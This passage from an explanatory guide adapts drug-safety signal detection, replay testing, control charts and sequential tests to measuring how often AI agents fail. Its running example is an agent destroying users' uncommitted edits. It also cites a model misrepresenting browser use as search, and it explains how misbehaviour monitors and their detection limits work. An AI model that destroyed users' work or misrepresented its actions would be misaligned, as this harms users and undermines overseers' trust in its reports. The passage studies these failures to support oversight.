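A threshold can be judged by its sensitivity (the share of real reactions it catches), its precision (the share of its signals that are real) and how early it catches reactions. Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to the 15 newly marketed drugs with the highest levels of reporting and found 481 signals between 1996 and 1998. Of these, 70% were already known reactions, 13% probably came from the disease being treated, and 17%, or about 82, needed further evaluation. The 70% is reassuring because the method found real reactions without anyone pointing to them. However, it doesn't show how many known reactions the method missed, so it can't be used to calculate sensitivity.

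Several later comparisons do report sensitivity, but against a weak yardstick. *Mining and evaluation of security alert signals of neuroprotective agents* took the information component's verdicts as the truth and scored the other measures against them, using reports from the Chinese city of Jinan:

| Minimum number of reports | Pairs of drug and event | Sensitivity of PRR alone | False positives of PRR alone | Precision of PRR alone |
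|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 286 | 100% | 4% | 83% |
| 5 | 172 | 100% | 1% | 94% |
| 11 | 92 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The false positive rate here is the share of pairs not flagged by the information component that the PRR did flag. With a minimum of three reports, adding the chi-squared condition raised precision to 97% but cut sensitivity to 73%. *Development of a drug risk analysis and assessment system*, a smaller comparison on one family of antibiotics, scored the measures the same way and found that the PRR's precision was 85% with three reports.

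Sensitivity in this table stays at 100% even with a minimum of 11 reports, but the calculation at each level covers only the pairs that meet the minimum. Requiring 11 reports excludes 194 of the 286 pairs with at least three, and any real reactions among those 194 do not count as misses. The two formulas also use the same four cells, so their agreement does not show that either is right about the drug.

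Label changes are a better benchmark because someone has investigated each one. The European Medicines Agency looked at 532 adverse reactions that had been added to the official information for 191 products, and checked whether a PRR-based screen would have prompted an investigation sooner than its usual methods had. It also counted the extra signals staff would have had to handle. Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance signal detection methods help detect drug safety issues earlier* reports that the screen added a great deal and worked best together with clinical trials, active surveillance and companies' periodic reports.

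A team's choice of threshold matters more than its choice of measure. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, a summary of European research on detection methods, recommends choosing a measure that is easy to use and interpret, and setting the threshold by weighing how early signals are detected against the number of signals and the staff available to examine them. A low threshold takes up reviewers' time with false signals, so real ones wait longer for review.

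The number of comparisons also matters. Chance alone produces a chi-squared value of at least 4 about one time in 20, and half of those results are unusually low counts. If the invented team checks ten versions against 50 kinds of complaint, it makes 500 comparisons, and about a dozen unusually high counts could meet the chi-squared threshold by chance before the count rule removes some. Hanai and colleagues therefore added a fourth condition, a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries. A few of their PRR signals still failed the information component's test, including two of the 62 for the antibiotic vancomycin, and they suspect these signals rest on too little data.

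### From signal to label

A statistical signal starts a process that, in Europe, has several further stages. Module IX sets most of the deadlines:

| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Experts read the reports and decide whether they support a new link | No fixed limit |
| Confirmation | A designated regulator decides whether the EU's drug-safety committee should take the matter up | 30 days |
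| Prioritisation | The committee decides how urgent the matter is and which procedure suits it | One committee meeting |
| Assessment | The company supplies all relevant data, and the committee judges whether the drug is responsible | 2 months for the data, 2 months for the review, with further rounds if needed |
| Label change | The company applies to change the official product information | For a company that reaches the conclusion itself, 3 months for an important risk and 6 months for others |

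An ordinary signal that needs new data thus takes at least five months to get from validation to a recommendation. In urgent cases, a company must tell the authorities within three working days of recognising a problem that could change the balance of a drug's risks and benefits, and regulators can act before the formal assessment ends.

During validation, report counts are no longer the main evidence. Reviewers set aside duplicates and check whether the label already covers the reaction. They ask whether the reaction followed the drug at a plausible interval, whether higher doses made it worse and whether the patient had another likely cause. They give weight to cases in which the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and more weight if it came back when the patient took the drug again. Disproportionality is one of many factors they consider. The European Medicines Agency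 states that some statistical signals need no further investigation, while some drug-event combinations that meet no statistical threshold do. The agency also keeps a list of serious events that medicines often cause, and reviewers look at every report of these events regardless of the statistics.

In 2025 the agency's staff examined 1,201 potential signals, two-thirds of them from screening the database, and sent only 33 (2.7%) to the committee. They closed 894 (74%) without validating them, kept 99 under observation and were still working on 175 at the end of the year. Not all the closed signals were false alarms, because reviewers also reject a signal when the drug's label already mentions the reaction.

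National regulators sent the committee another 27 signals, for a total of 60. By the end of the year, 26 had led to changes in the product information, 12 to routine monitoring and one to a wider legal review. The other 21 were still open. The new label entries range in severity from eyelash growth with the cancer drug afatinib to appendicitis with the antipsychotic clozapine and a serious brain infection with some cell therapies for blood cancers.

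The EU abolished one part of the system because it yielded so little. From 2018, a pilot scheme required companies to monitor EudraVigilance for selected drugs and notify regulators of signals that needed further analysis. By the end of 2025 they had sent 61 notifications, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one.

### Papers that stop at the ratio

Regulators publish much of their data, and free software computes all four measures in minutes. As a result, researchers have published many papers that each cover one drug, list the events that pass the cut-offs and present them as risks. Cutroneo and colleagues object that many of these researchers infer causes, estimate how common a reaction is or rank drugs by safety, none of which the data can support. Researchers often cannot do the validation step because the public US files leave out the written narratives. Cutroneo and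 colleagues add that regulators do not notice most of these papers and later research does not corroborate them.

In *Safety analysis of pemigatinib*, Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2023) found 13 signals in 203 reports, including death, disease progression and hospice care. Pemigatinib treats advanced bile duct cancer, which kills most patients within a few years, so these signals may reflect the disease rather than the drug. The study accepted a signal only if four measures agreed, but the formula it gives for the EBGM is just the observed count divided by the expected count, with no shrinkage. For loss of nails, with three reports, the PRR was 115, the ROR 117 and the EBGM 114, so close to one another that their agreement adds little evidence. Adding half a report to both the observed and expected counts would have lowered the ratio to about 7.

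The disease a drug treats can also produce a signal. In *Evaluation and study of adverse reactions to imiglucerase*, Hong and Zhou (2025) found that the strongest signal for imiglucerase, a treatment for the inherited disorder Gaucher disease, was Gaucher disease itself. They recognised this as an artefact, probably caused by people reporting that the treatment had not worked. They then compared the drug with other treatments for the same condition and concluded that its many reports of bone problems probably reflected the disease too. The same problem arises if an agent team gives one version the riskiest work. A version that handles most database migrations will attract more complaints about lost data even if it is the most careful one.

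In response to the flood, 34 experts from universities, companies and regulators agreed on a reporting guideline called READUS-PV. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes it as a checklist of 14 items for an article and four more for its abstract. It covers how to report an analysis but not how to conduct one. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, a commentary, welcomes the checklist but calls its value in reducing false positives speculative until somebody tests it on real papers.

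A checklist may not be enough. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment*, say they followed READUS-PV strictly, yet they ranked prostate cancer drugs by their reporting odds ratios for heart problems and offered the ranking as help in choosing a drug for patients with heart disease. If doctors already steer patients with weak hearts towards a drug they consider gentler, that drug will have more reports of heart failure and rank near the top.

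### What an agent team can borrow

The most useful practice to copy is separating the decision to investigate from the decision to act. Three complaints with a high ratio are a reasonable trigger for reading the sessions behind them, but not for a standing rule. The European system can set a low initial threshold because meeting it commits reviewers only to a closer look. The system also records which signals reviewers declined to pursue and why, so the next person who sees the same pattern can build on their work.

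The European Medicines Agency advises every organisation to test its thresholds on its own database, since performance depends on what the database contains. An agent team should likewise test the drug regulators' numbers before adopting them, and it can do so using failures it already understands. The team can apply a candidate threshold to last year's complaints, then count how many real faults the threshold would have caught, how many days sooner, and how many false leads somebody would have had to read.

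The largest difference is that a company running the agent itself knows how many sessions each version had, so it can compare failures per session directly. The result may be quite different. Suppose version B ran 100,000 sessions that month and the other versions ran 480,000. Complaints about deleted files would then come to 4 per 100,000 sessions for version B and 2.1 for the others, a ratio of 1.9 instead of 9.6. The ratios differ because version B drew only a fifth as many complaints per session overall, so deleted-file complaints make up a larger share of its total.

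Which ratio is closer to the truth depends on why version B drew fewer complaints. If it works better in other respects, 1.9 is right and the PRR of 9.6 is too high. If its users seldom complain about anything, they underreport deleted files too, and 9.6 is closer. Unlike session counts, the PRR corrects for a general reluctance to complain, so it is worth computing even for a team with complete session counts, as long as complaints are its only record of the failures. A team that can find the failures in its logs, as in the weekly estimate of 150, doesn't need the PRR.

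Comparing shares of complaints can also hide a signal, a problem drug monitors call masking. If an unrelated fault brought version B 600 extra complaints about slow responses, the same four complaints about deleted files would give a PRR of 2.4 and a chi-squared of 1.3. They would no longer count as a signal, even though nothing about the deletions had changed.

The pace of drug safety doesn't suit AI agents either. Five months is tolerable for a drug that will stay on the market for decades, but a coding model may not last five months. A company can also change an agent overnight with a new prompt, while a drug remains the same substance. The standard ratios are designed to detect a link that is constant over time. For sudden changes, such as a bad batch from a factory, the agency suggests tracking jumps in the number of reports, though it warns that this method has had little testing. An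 agent team should probably track such jumps after every update.

A standing rule can also have a larger effect than a line on a drug label. A doctor can skip a line about eyelashes in a few seconds, and the drug works as before, whereas a line in an agent's instructions can change what the agent does in every session. Labels still show what happens when adding lines is easier than removing them. Cutroneo and colleagues write that European product information lists some reactions as a precaution, with no real evidence that the drug causes them, and that health professionals rarely consult this information when they make decisions.

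Finally, an agent team can test whether a failure recurs. Drug reviewers prize this kind of evidence but seldom have it, because giving a patient a suspect drug again just to see whether the reaction returns might hurt the patient. An agent team can put its agent back in the situation where it deleted the files, in a copy of the project, and run it a hundred times.

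## Telling a one-off from a recurring failure by rerunning and monitoring

A hundred reruns can teach a team a lot about a failure that happens in one run out of three, but very little about one that happens in one run out of a thousand. The hypothetical team should therefore work out how much it can learn from a given number of runs before paying for them.

### Intervals for small counts

Suppose a team reads 1,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds one failure. The best single estimate of the failure rate is 0.1%, but quite different rates could easily produce the same count. A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of plausible rates. If the true rate were at the lower end, the team would have a 2.5% chance of finding this many failures or more, and if it were at the upper end, a 2.5% chance of finding this many or fewer. Here the interval is about 0.0025% to 0.56%, so the highest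 plausible rate is some 220 times the lowest. Three failures in 1,000 sessions would give about 0.06% to 0.87%, a 14-fold range.

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent's true failure rate is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs will contain no failures. A team that finds none can estimate the highest failure rate it can't yet rule out by setting the chance of a clean record, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5%, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of runs. This gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n unless n is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

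| Runs without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 99% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 98% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Public AI safety tests are often too small to catch rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a set of 313 prompts has a 73% chance of drawing no harmful answers from a model that gives one per 1,000 prompts. Cutting that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest set in the paper's review has 2,100.

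A clean record can also mislead when the agent earned it under supervision that is later removed. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) discusses a policy that lets an agent act alone after ten runs that a person has approved. Ten clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 25.9%, and that figure applies only to the agent working with a reviewer. If the reviewer was catching bad actions, the agent may fail more often when it acts alone.

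When a team estimates how often a failure occurs, it should leave out the failure that prompted the inquiry. Suppose an agent can fail in 100 different ways, each with a rate of one in 100,000 sessions. The chance that at least one of these failures occurs in any 1,000 sessions is 63%, and a failure that occurs once in those sessions will appear to have a rate of one in 1,000, a hundred times its real rate. The team can use the original failure to decide what to look for, but it should estimate the rate from fresh sessions.

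### Putting the agent back where it failed

Replay means running the agent again from the situation in which it failed. In the invented case, the team copies the user's project, including the half-finished edits, restores the conversation up to the point where the agent began to investigate the failing tests, and lets it continue. Suppose the team does this 100 times and the agent destroys the edits in 30. The 95% interval for the failure rate in that situation is 21% to 40%, so the failure is not a fluke. If every loss happened this way, the overall rate of one in 200 would mean that the agent reaches such a situation in about one in 60 sessions with uncommitted work.

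The failure rate depends on where the team restarts the run. If it restarts after the agent has already blamed the edits, most reruns may end in a loss. If it restarts from the user's first message, few may. Both rates are useful, but the higher one is not the rate users experience. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses this difference to find the step that mattered, by rerunning the agent from a chosen step and measuring how the mix of outcomes shifts.

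*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared replaying a run from the failing step with rerunning the whole task, using 536 failures by three multi-agent systems on web tasks. The replay fed each system its recorded model answers and tool results until just before the failure, then let it run live. The same failure came back in 81% of replays and 68% of complete reruns. Replay's advantage was about 10 percentage points when it reused two or three recorded steps and 26 points when it reused nine or more, so replay should help most on long tasks.

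The systems had failed these very hard tasks in 536 of 600 attempts, so the high percentages wouldn't carry over to a rare failure. The successful runs were no more stable. Luan and colleagues reran 54 of them three times each at temperature 0, and 39 failed at least once.

A rerun can pass even when the system repeats its original mistake. In one task, the system had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023, but it never obtained the weather records. On a complete rerun it still had no records, but it guessed 30% from general historical patterns, and the automatic checker accepted the answer. So the invented team should check each replay for lost edits as well as passing tests.

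#### Restoring the surroundings

A replay tests the agent fairly only if the environment is the same as in the original run. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) checked this on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs without a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. With the declared settings, 42 of the 71 replays matched the original in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before every step raised the number to 68.

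Most of the mismatches were superficial, such as a different login token in the printed text. When Liu and Lu compared only database changes and test results, 66 runs matched under the declared settings and 70 with the resets. But a live agent reads the printed text and might react to such differences. In one case, two reconstructions passed every check, but the same request for a password-reset code then wrote different data in each because their random-number generators were in different states. A team should therefore record hidden settings such as the random seed when it saves a failure, since nobody can recover them from the log.

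Restoring an agent's original environment is sometimes too dangerous. If the agent deleted a production database, rerunning it with access to the real one could repeat the harm. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's solution, in which a second language model simulates the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed another model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it which was real. It wrongly chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

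#### Changing the words, then the task

If the failure recurs on an exact replay, the team can test how much of the situation it depends on. The team first rewords the request, for example from "get the tests passing" to "fix the build", and leaves the project unchanged. If the failure disappears, it may depend on a phrase that few users will type. If the failure still occurs, the team also changes the project, keeping only the feature it suspects is the cause, in this case unfinished edits that make the tests fail.

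*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automated this last step. For each failure, a language model proposed a cause and built "sibling" tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed the subject, the data or the file format. The same agent then attempted them. *ProbeAgent* required at least three siblings for a verdict and counted each sibling once, however many times the failure recurred in it. If the failure recurred in at least two-thirds of the siblings, it was classed as a behaviour of the agent, and if it recurred in none, as specific to the original task.

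| Result for 119 proposed explanations | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Error recurred in no sibling | 48 | 40.3% |
| Error recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 | 21.8% |
| Error recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 | 16.8% |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 | 21.0% |

Each of these failures had a plausible stated explanation, but that explanation held reliably on new tasks in only one case in six. A team that writes a general rule from one well-explained failure should expect to be wrong often.

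Three siblings is a small sample, though. An error that recurs in 30% of siblings has a 34% chance of appearing in none of the three and a 22% chance of appearing in two or more, so it could get either label. Sibling tasks are also easy to build badly. In 1,451 rounds of construction, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates and a reviewing model rejected another 638, most often because an agent could pass by taking a shortcut.

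Reruns are good for telling a failure that nearly always happens from one that hardly ever does, but bad for finer comparisons. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) estimates that when the success rates of several recovery actions differ by 5 to 10 percentage points, proving which action is best takes hundreds or thousands of runs per action.

### Rare everywhere, or certain in a rare situation

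A failure may recur even after twenty clean replays. Its rate in that situation could still be as high as 14%, and it may not depend on the situation at all. For example, an agent might have a scattered failure, losing work in a random one in 1,000 sessions, whatever the project. A replay of any particular loss would nearly always come out clean, yet 20 users a day would go on losing work. A concentrated failure could have the same overall rate if the agent lost work every time in one unusual kind of project and never elsewhere, and one session in 1,000 involved such a project.

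The two look the same in a count of complaints but differ under testing. Running 5,000 different sessions gives a 99.3% chance of finding either one. If the team instead runs 50 sessions 100 times each, it still has a 99.3% chance of finding the scattered failure but only a 5% chance of finding the concentrated one, because it has tried only 50 projects. Replays help to tell them apart once a failure has turned up, but to find new failures, a team should run many different sessions.

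A narrow rule may be enough when a failure is concentrated in particular situations. When it is scattered, the team can't specify when a rule should apply, so the rule would have to cover every session, and an automatic check may be better.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each request its own failure probability, which they estimate from the model's word probabilities or by sampling many answers. If the requests have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

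1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This reduces to the earlier formula when all the probabilities are equal. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk could be high even when no single request often produced a bad answer. In other cases, much of the risk came from a few requests with high probabilities, so they looked for a way to predict how likely the worst request in a much larger set would be to produce a bad answer.

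Jones and colleagues found that the failure probability of the worst request usually grows in a regular way with the number of requests. Each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the negative logarithm of that probability by roughly the same factor. For example, if the worst of 100 requests fails 0.01% of the time and the worst of 1,000 fails 0.1% of the time, the negative base-10 logarithm falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to 2.25 and then 1.69, so the worst of 10,000 should fail about 0.6% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 2%. The researchers fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in a test set.

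In tests that used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is accurate enough to warn a company that a failure it has never seen is likely to appear after release, but not to set a threshold for a rule. The experiments tested single answers from 2024 Claude models. An agent's run can take dozens of steps, so estimating a separate probability for each situation would take far more computation.

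A company with plenty of traffic can test directly how widespread a failure is. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million past ChatGPT conversations, cut each off at a user's message and had a different model write the next reply. Other models then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The resulting forecasts of how often misbehaviour would occur after release had a median error of a factor of 1.5. In the worst miss, the researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

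OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. An unknown kind of misbehaviour must be more common than that to be found reliably. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. But a kind that appears ten times on average will often appear only eight or nine times, so they could claim reliable detection only for kinds expected to appear about 20 times, or once in 35,000 replies.

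Three other papers go below that floor by making rare events happen more often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that misbehaves more often, then weights each bad answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. An answer with a 10% chance from the unsafe version and a 0.01% chance from the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers methods for estimating probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. One method breaks an event into a chain of likelier steps and multiplies their probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts would make 12 models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, without access to the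 models' internals. Its estimates depend on a reference distribution of prompts, so they would mislead a company whose users write differently.

### Ordinary variation and the urge to correct it

Even if nothing about the invented agent changes, the number of people whose work it loses will vary from day to day around an average of 20. If the losses are independent, the daily count would have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, and would reach 27 or more on two or three days a month.

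Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Labs in the 1920s, distinguished between common and special causes of variation. Common causes are the many small, constant influences that make results vary around a stable level. A special cause is something unusual, such as a faulty update. Shewhart's control chart separates the two with limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the average. For the invented team, the limits are about 7 and 33, and chance alone would push the count above 33 on about one day a year. Real counts vary more because sessions share users and outages, so the team should set its limits from its own past data.

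W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who built on Shewhart's work, used a funnel to show what happens when people treat common causes as special ones. As the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops a marble through a funnel aimed at a target on a sheet of paper, and the marble stops some distance away. The best policy is to leave the funnel where it is. Many people instead move it after every drop, as far as the last miss, in the opposite direction. Advantive's *Statistical Process Control 101* notes that some call this the "human nature" approach.

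Moving the funnel to compensate for each miss doubles the variance. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the independent random errors of successive drops, each with variance σ². The first marble lands at e₁, so the person moves the funnel to −e₁, and the second lands at e₂ − e₁. The person then moves the funnel by −(e₂ − e₁), to −e₂, and the third marble lands at e₃ − e₂. Every later landing also combines two errors, so its variance is 2σ² and the typical miss grows by 41%.

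Other ways of correcting are worse. If the person places the funnel on the opposite side of the target from the last miss and at the same distance, regardless of where it was before, the misses swing back and forth and grow without limit. If the person places it over the last landing point, the marble wanders away from the target. Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* uses Deming's word "tampering" for harmful changes people make in reaction to chance events. In the Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)*, volunteers with a toy catapult produced the most variation when they adjusted it to hit a target distance.

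A team running an agent can tamper too. After a user loses work, the team adds the rule "ask before discarding anything". A week later someone finds that the agent spent the night waiting for an answer, so the team adds "don't stop for routine deletions". If both incidents were chance results from an agent with a steady balance between caution and speed, each new rule shifts that balance for no good reason. The funnel is a reason not to write a rule for each incident when the failure rate is stable and the incidents have only their rarity in common. But a stable rate can still be too high, as 20 losses a day would be, and then the team needs one change aimed at all the losses, such as saving a copy before any command that can destroy work.

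Tampering is hard for the team to notice because it seems to work. Suppose the team adds a rule after every day with 27 or more losses. The next day will have about 20 on average even if the rule does nothing, so the team will see a fall of a quarter or more and credit the rule.

Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that the lesson doesn't apply everywhere, since continuous process industries have used active control with excellent results for decades. The derivation above assumed that each error is independent of the last. If successive errors have a correlation r, constant correction gives a variance of 2σ²(1 − r), which is lower than σ² when r is above one half. A chemical plant whose temperature drifts slowly has a high r, and so does an agent whose faulty update will cause the same failure tomorrow. When a failure will recur like this, the team should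 act at once, usually by removing the update. The control chart and the replay help the team establish which kind of failure it has.

### Deciding as the runs come in

If a team testing for recurrence repeats an ordinary significance test after every run so that it can stop as soon as the answer is clear, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a standard test applied continuously raised false alarms on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another, although nothing in those streams had changed.

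The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows for repeated looks. The team first chooses two rates, say 0.1%, which it could live with, and 1%, which it could not. It also chooses how often it is willing to be wrong: a 5% chance of concluding 1% when the truth is 0.1%, and a 10% chance of the reverse. It then tracks how much better the higher rate explains the results so far. This likelihood ratio starts at 1, and each run multiplies it:

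- a failure multiplies it by 0.01 / 0.001 = 10
- a clean run multiplies it by 0.99 / 0.999 ≈ 0.991

The team stops and concludes that the failure rate is 1% if the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10) / 0.05 = 18, or 0.1% if it falls to 0.10 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.105. One failure can raise the ratio to at most 10, so a single failure is never enough to conclude 1%. Two failures can raise it to 100, and about 190 clean runs would bring it back below 18.

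| Failures so far | Conclude 1% if the last of them came by run | Conclude 0.1% if there are no more by run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 249 |
| 1 | – | 505 |
| 2 | 191 | 760 |
| 3 | 446 | 1,016 |

The test ends if it reaches a limit in the right-hand column, and later failures then don't count. For example, three failures within 446 runs are enough only if the first came by run 249, because 249 clean runs would have ended the test in favour of 0.1%. Because the test takes clean runs into account, the number of failures it requires depends on how quickly they occur. The minimum of three reports in drug safety and the vote counters that some agents attach to lessons in their memory don't take clean runs into account.

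On average, this test takes about 220 runs if the true failure rate is 1% and about 310 if it is 0.1%. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits needs 531. No other test with those error limits needs fewer runs on average at either failure rate. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses the method to check whether an agent has become worse and gives a similar saving. When the test compares a pass rate of 90% with one of 80%, an agent that still passes 90% of its tasks needs about 52 trials instead of 109.

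The test only distinguishes between the two failure rates the team chose. If the true rate is between them, at about 0.4%, either conclusion is quite likely and the test takes longer. Its error rates also hold only if the runs are independent, so ten losses from one outage should count as one. The team must start with fresh runs, because including the original failure would put the ratio at 10 before any testing.

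Vaccine-safety monitors use the same approach. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network of health-care organisations, has checked reactions to new vaccines every week with a version of Wald's test that doesn't require choosing a single higher rate in advance. Weekly checks let monitors find a serious reaction while most people are still unvaccinated.

### Watching for a change in live use

Wald's test ends with a decision, but the agent keeps working and its failure rate may rise later. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for this in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It adds up the evidence for a higher rate but never lets the total fall below zero, so a long good spell can't hide a recent change. Suppose the invented team wants to notice a rise from 20 losses a day to 25. Each evening it updates a score S:

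S = the larger of 0 and (S + today's losses − 22.4)

The 22.4 is the daily count that would be equally likely at either rate. The team raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay, as these approximate figures show:

| Method | False alarms if the rate stays at 20 | Average delay after a rise to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on any day with 34 or more losses | One a year | 20 days |
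| CUSUM, threshold 18 | About one a year | About a week |
| CUSUM, threshold 27 | One every six or seven years | 11 days |

The control chart's daily limit works well for detecting a sudden jump, but it uses only the current day's data, so it is slow to detect a modest rise. At five extra losses a day, 100 more people would lose their work during its 20-day delay, compared with fewer than 40 under the CUSUM with the lower threshold. The lower threshold is the better choice as long as an alarm leads only to an afternoon of reading logs.

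The same method can work inside a single run. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) set CUSUM alarms on measurements of each step, such as the model's uncertainty about its next word, across 2,823 runs. The monitors were trained only on healthy runs and took microseconds per step. Having a second model judge every step can cost more than running the agent. The monitors did best on failures that develop gradually. They initially detected only 28% of cases of corrupted content, such as false information in a tool's result, and an added content check raised that to 59%. They also have little time to catch a sudden failure, such as an agent erasing a user's edits with one command.

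A CUSUM needs a stable starting rate, which an AI product may not have. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists shifting prompts, new users, model updates and hostile use among the things that can change after release. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during the life of one GPT-5 model than between that model and the next, though changes to system prompts may explain some of this. A team should therefore record every such change alongside the daily count and reset the starting rate after a deliberate change.

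The grader can change as well. If a language model labels sessions as losses, a new version of that model may label more of them that way even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. *Who Drifted* addresses this with separate tests for the system and its judge. A simple safeguard is to have the grader score the same few hundred old sessions every week. If their scores change, the grader has changed, and the team should resolve that before attributing a rise in losses to the agent.

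## Weighing harm against the cost of a rule, and when one case is enough

Whether to add a rule depends on how much harm the failure does and how much the rule disrupts work, as well as on the measured failure rate. A failure rate of one in 1,000 is tolerable for misspelled headings but not for wiped databases, and a rule that interrupts a third of all sessions must prevent far more harm than one that hardly anybody notices.

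### The break-even point

The decision depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the failure happens in a given run
- e, the share of those failures that the rule would prevent
- L, the average loss when the failure happens
- c, the average cost of the rule per run, including all the runs in which nothing would have gone wrong

The team must measure L and c in the same unit, such as minutes of users' time. On average the rule prevents p × e × L of harm per run, so it is worth adding when

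p × e × L > c

The cost c covers interruptions, slower runs, tasks the agent wrongly declines, and worse results on unrelated work, such as the drop in pass rates that one rules file caused.

For the invented company, "never delete files without asking" would produce 6,700 questions a day. If each takes a user half a minute to answer, users would spend 3,350 minutes a day on them. The 20 daily losses waste two hours each, or 2,400 minutes in total, so the rule would waste more time than it saved even if it prevented every loss. If a question took only 20 seconds, the rule would have to prevent 93% of the losses to save as much time as it used.

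A second rule would have the agent save a copy before any command that can discard uncommitted work. In the week that the team searched its logs, the agent ran such commands in 2,000 sessions, and 110 of those sessions ended in a loss. At five seconds a copy, the rule would take less than three hours a week and could save 220. It would miss the other 40 or so losses, which happened in other ways, so e is at most 73%, but the time it could save is still almost 80 times the time it would take. The evidence about the failure is the same for both rules, but only the second is worth having.

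### How many failures are enough

A team rarely knows p and has to estimate it from a few failures and whatever it believed beforehand. Statisticians often express the earlier belief as a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which works as if the team had already seen a failures in a + b runs. After k failures in n new runs, the estimated failure rate is

(a + k) ÷ (a + b + n)

Putting this estimate in place of p and solving for k gives the number of failures that justifies the rule:

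k > c(a + b + n) ÷ (eL) − a

Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 499.5, equivalent to half a failure in 500 earlier runs, or an expected rate of one in 1,000. This rate might come from the previous model. The team then examines 1,000 new runs and finds k failures. If the rule would prevent 80% of failures and cost 0.01 units per run, it is worth adding when k exceeds 18.75/L − 0.5, where L is the harm per failure in the same units.

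| Loss per failure | Failure rate at which the rule breaks even | Failures needed in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 80 | 19 |
| 5 | 1 in 400 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 in 800 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 |
| 500 | 1 in 40,000 | 0 |

No single number of failures suits every row. A team that always waits for three will add a rule too soon in the first row and too late in the last three. The required number also grows with the number of runs. With a loss of 5, four failures are enough in 1,000 runs, but 26 are needed in 10,000. As before, the count should leave out the incident that prompted the inquiry, unless the team is counting every run to date.

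A team doesn't need a statistically significant result to justify adding a rule. The harm from failures and the cost of the rule both add up over many runs, so only the average estimate of the failure rate matters, however wide the interval around it. A significance test limits how often a team adds an unnecessary rule, but it doesn't account for how bad that mistake is compared with leaving out a rule that is needed.

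The zero in the last row depends heavily on the starting belief. A team could imagine thousands of disasters, and if it gave each a prior rate of one in 1,000, it would write thousands of rules. For a failure that nobody has seen, a rate of one in a million may be more reasonable, which the team can set by lowering a to 0.0005. With a loss of 500, k must then exceed 0.037, so the team needs one failure before it writes the rule. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the estimated rate is one in three million. With one failure in those runs, it is one in 1,500. The difference is so large because, under this starting belief, the failure is either practically impossible or fairly common, and one occurrence rules out the first.

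At a break-even rate of one failure in 40,000 runs, the team would need about 500 failures in 20 million runs to justify a rule. A single failure is not enough unless the loss is much larger or the rule is much less burdensome.

### The value of one more case

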